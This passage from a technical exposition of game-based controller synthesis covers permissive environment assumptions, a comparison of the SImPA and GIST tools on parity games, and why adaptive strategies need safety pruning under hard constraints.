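The agent cannot force an implementable assumption to fail, so choosing one solves the problem of the blocked door. Krishna and colleagues instead solve it by restricting the agent's strategies.

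Permissiveness matters when the opponent can help in several ways. Suppose the robot must keep visiting a kitchen with two doors. Assuming that the left door keeps opening is sufficient, but it excludes plays where the robot always uses the right door. Nayak's method would group the two openings and require only that, if the opponent keeps getting the chance to open a kitchen door, it keeps opening at least one of them.

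This is a live group like those in the strategy templates, but it applies to the opponent's moves instead of the agent's. The method also applies the templates' other two kinds of rule, prohibited and co-live actions, to the opponent's moves. For parity conditions, some live groups apply only if the play keeps visiting certain states.

The algorithm finds the live groups for a goal that the agent must visit again and again by working backwards from that goal. It adds all states from which the agent can force its way to the states found so far. It then collects the opponent's moves that lead into this set, makes them a live group, adds the states where they start, and repeats. For parity conditions, the complete method takes $O(n^4)$ time, where $n$ is the number of states.

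Nayak compared a prototype, SImPA, with a reimplementation of an older tool called GIST on 230 parity games. SImPA found an assumption for every game and took 65 seconds on average. GIST timed out after an hour on 59 games and found no assumption for another 20. GIST looks for a smallest set of assumptions, which is an NP-hard problem, and its assumptions can only require single moves to recur, not groups of moves.

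The result is less useful for a safety constraint. If the constraint is that a drone must not collide with another, the computed assumption would forbid the other drone from making any move after which the two could not avoid a collision even by cooperating. This assumption could serve as a contract with a drone whose designers agree to it, but it gives no protection from any other drone.

### Learning under a hard constraint

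A hard constraint must hold against every opponent, and the adaptive strategy does not guarantee this. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent always shows the side that the agent did not choose. An agent that shows heads until the coins match will show heads forever. The opponent then shows only tails, so an assumption fails and the specification holds. The adaptive agent notices all the tails and switches to tails, and the opponent replies with heads. With probability one, the opponent keeps showing both sides and the coins never match, which violates the specification.

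Against a non-adversarial opponent, the adaptive strategy satisfies the specification with probability 1, but not in every possible run. There is a probability-zero case in which the agent draws the wrong strategy at every step.

For recurring goals, any finite number of mistakes is harmless because the agent can still visit every room infinitely often, but a crash is permanent. Suppose the courier makes repeated trips and draws a strategy for each one from a library that includes a wrong strategy, which takes the short route. If the probability of drawing that strategy falls as slowly as in matching pennies, it stays above 0.07 for the first hundred trips, and the courier is more likely than not to crash at the ledge during them. If the trips continued indefinitely, the courier would crash with probability one, even though the probability of choosing the wrong strategy converges to zero.

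As with reinforcement learning, the solution is to prune first, here before building the library. The agent then stays safe whichever strategy it draws. Krishna and colleagues already do something similar when they delete the moves that lead out of $R$.

Pruning without the recurring assumptions removes no extra actions as long as the opponent can still fulfil those assumptions after a crash. In a game without chance, an opponent that can force a crash can do so in finitely many steps. It can then open all the doors, so assuming that the doors keep opening cannot make an unsafe action safe.
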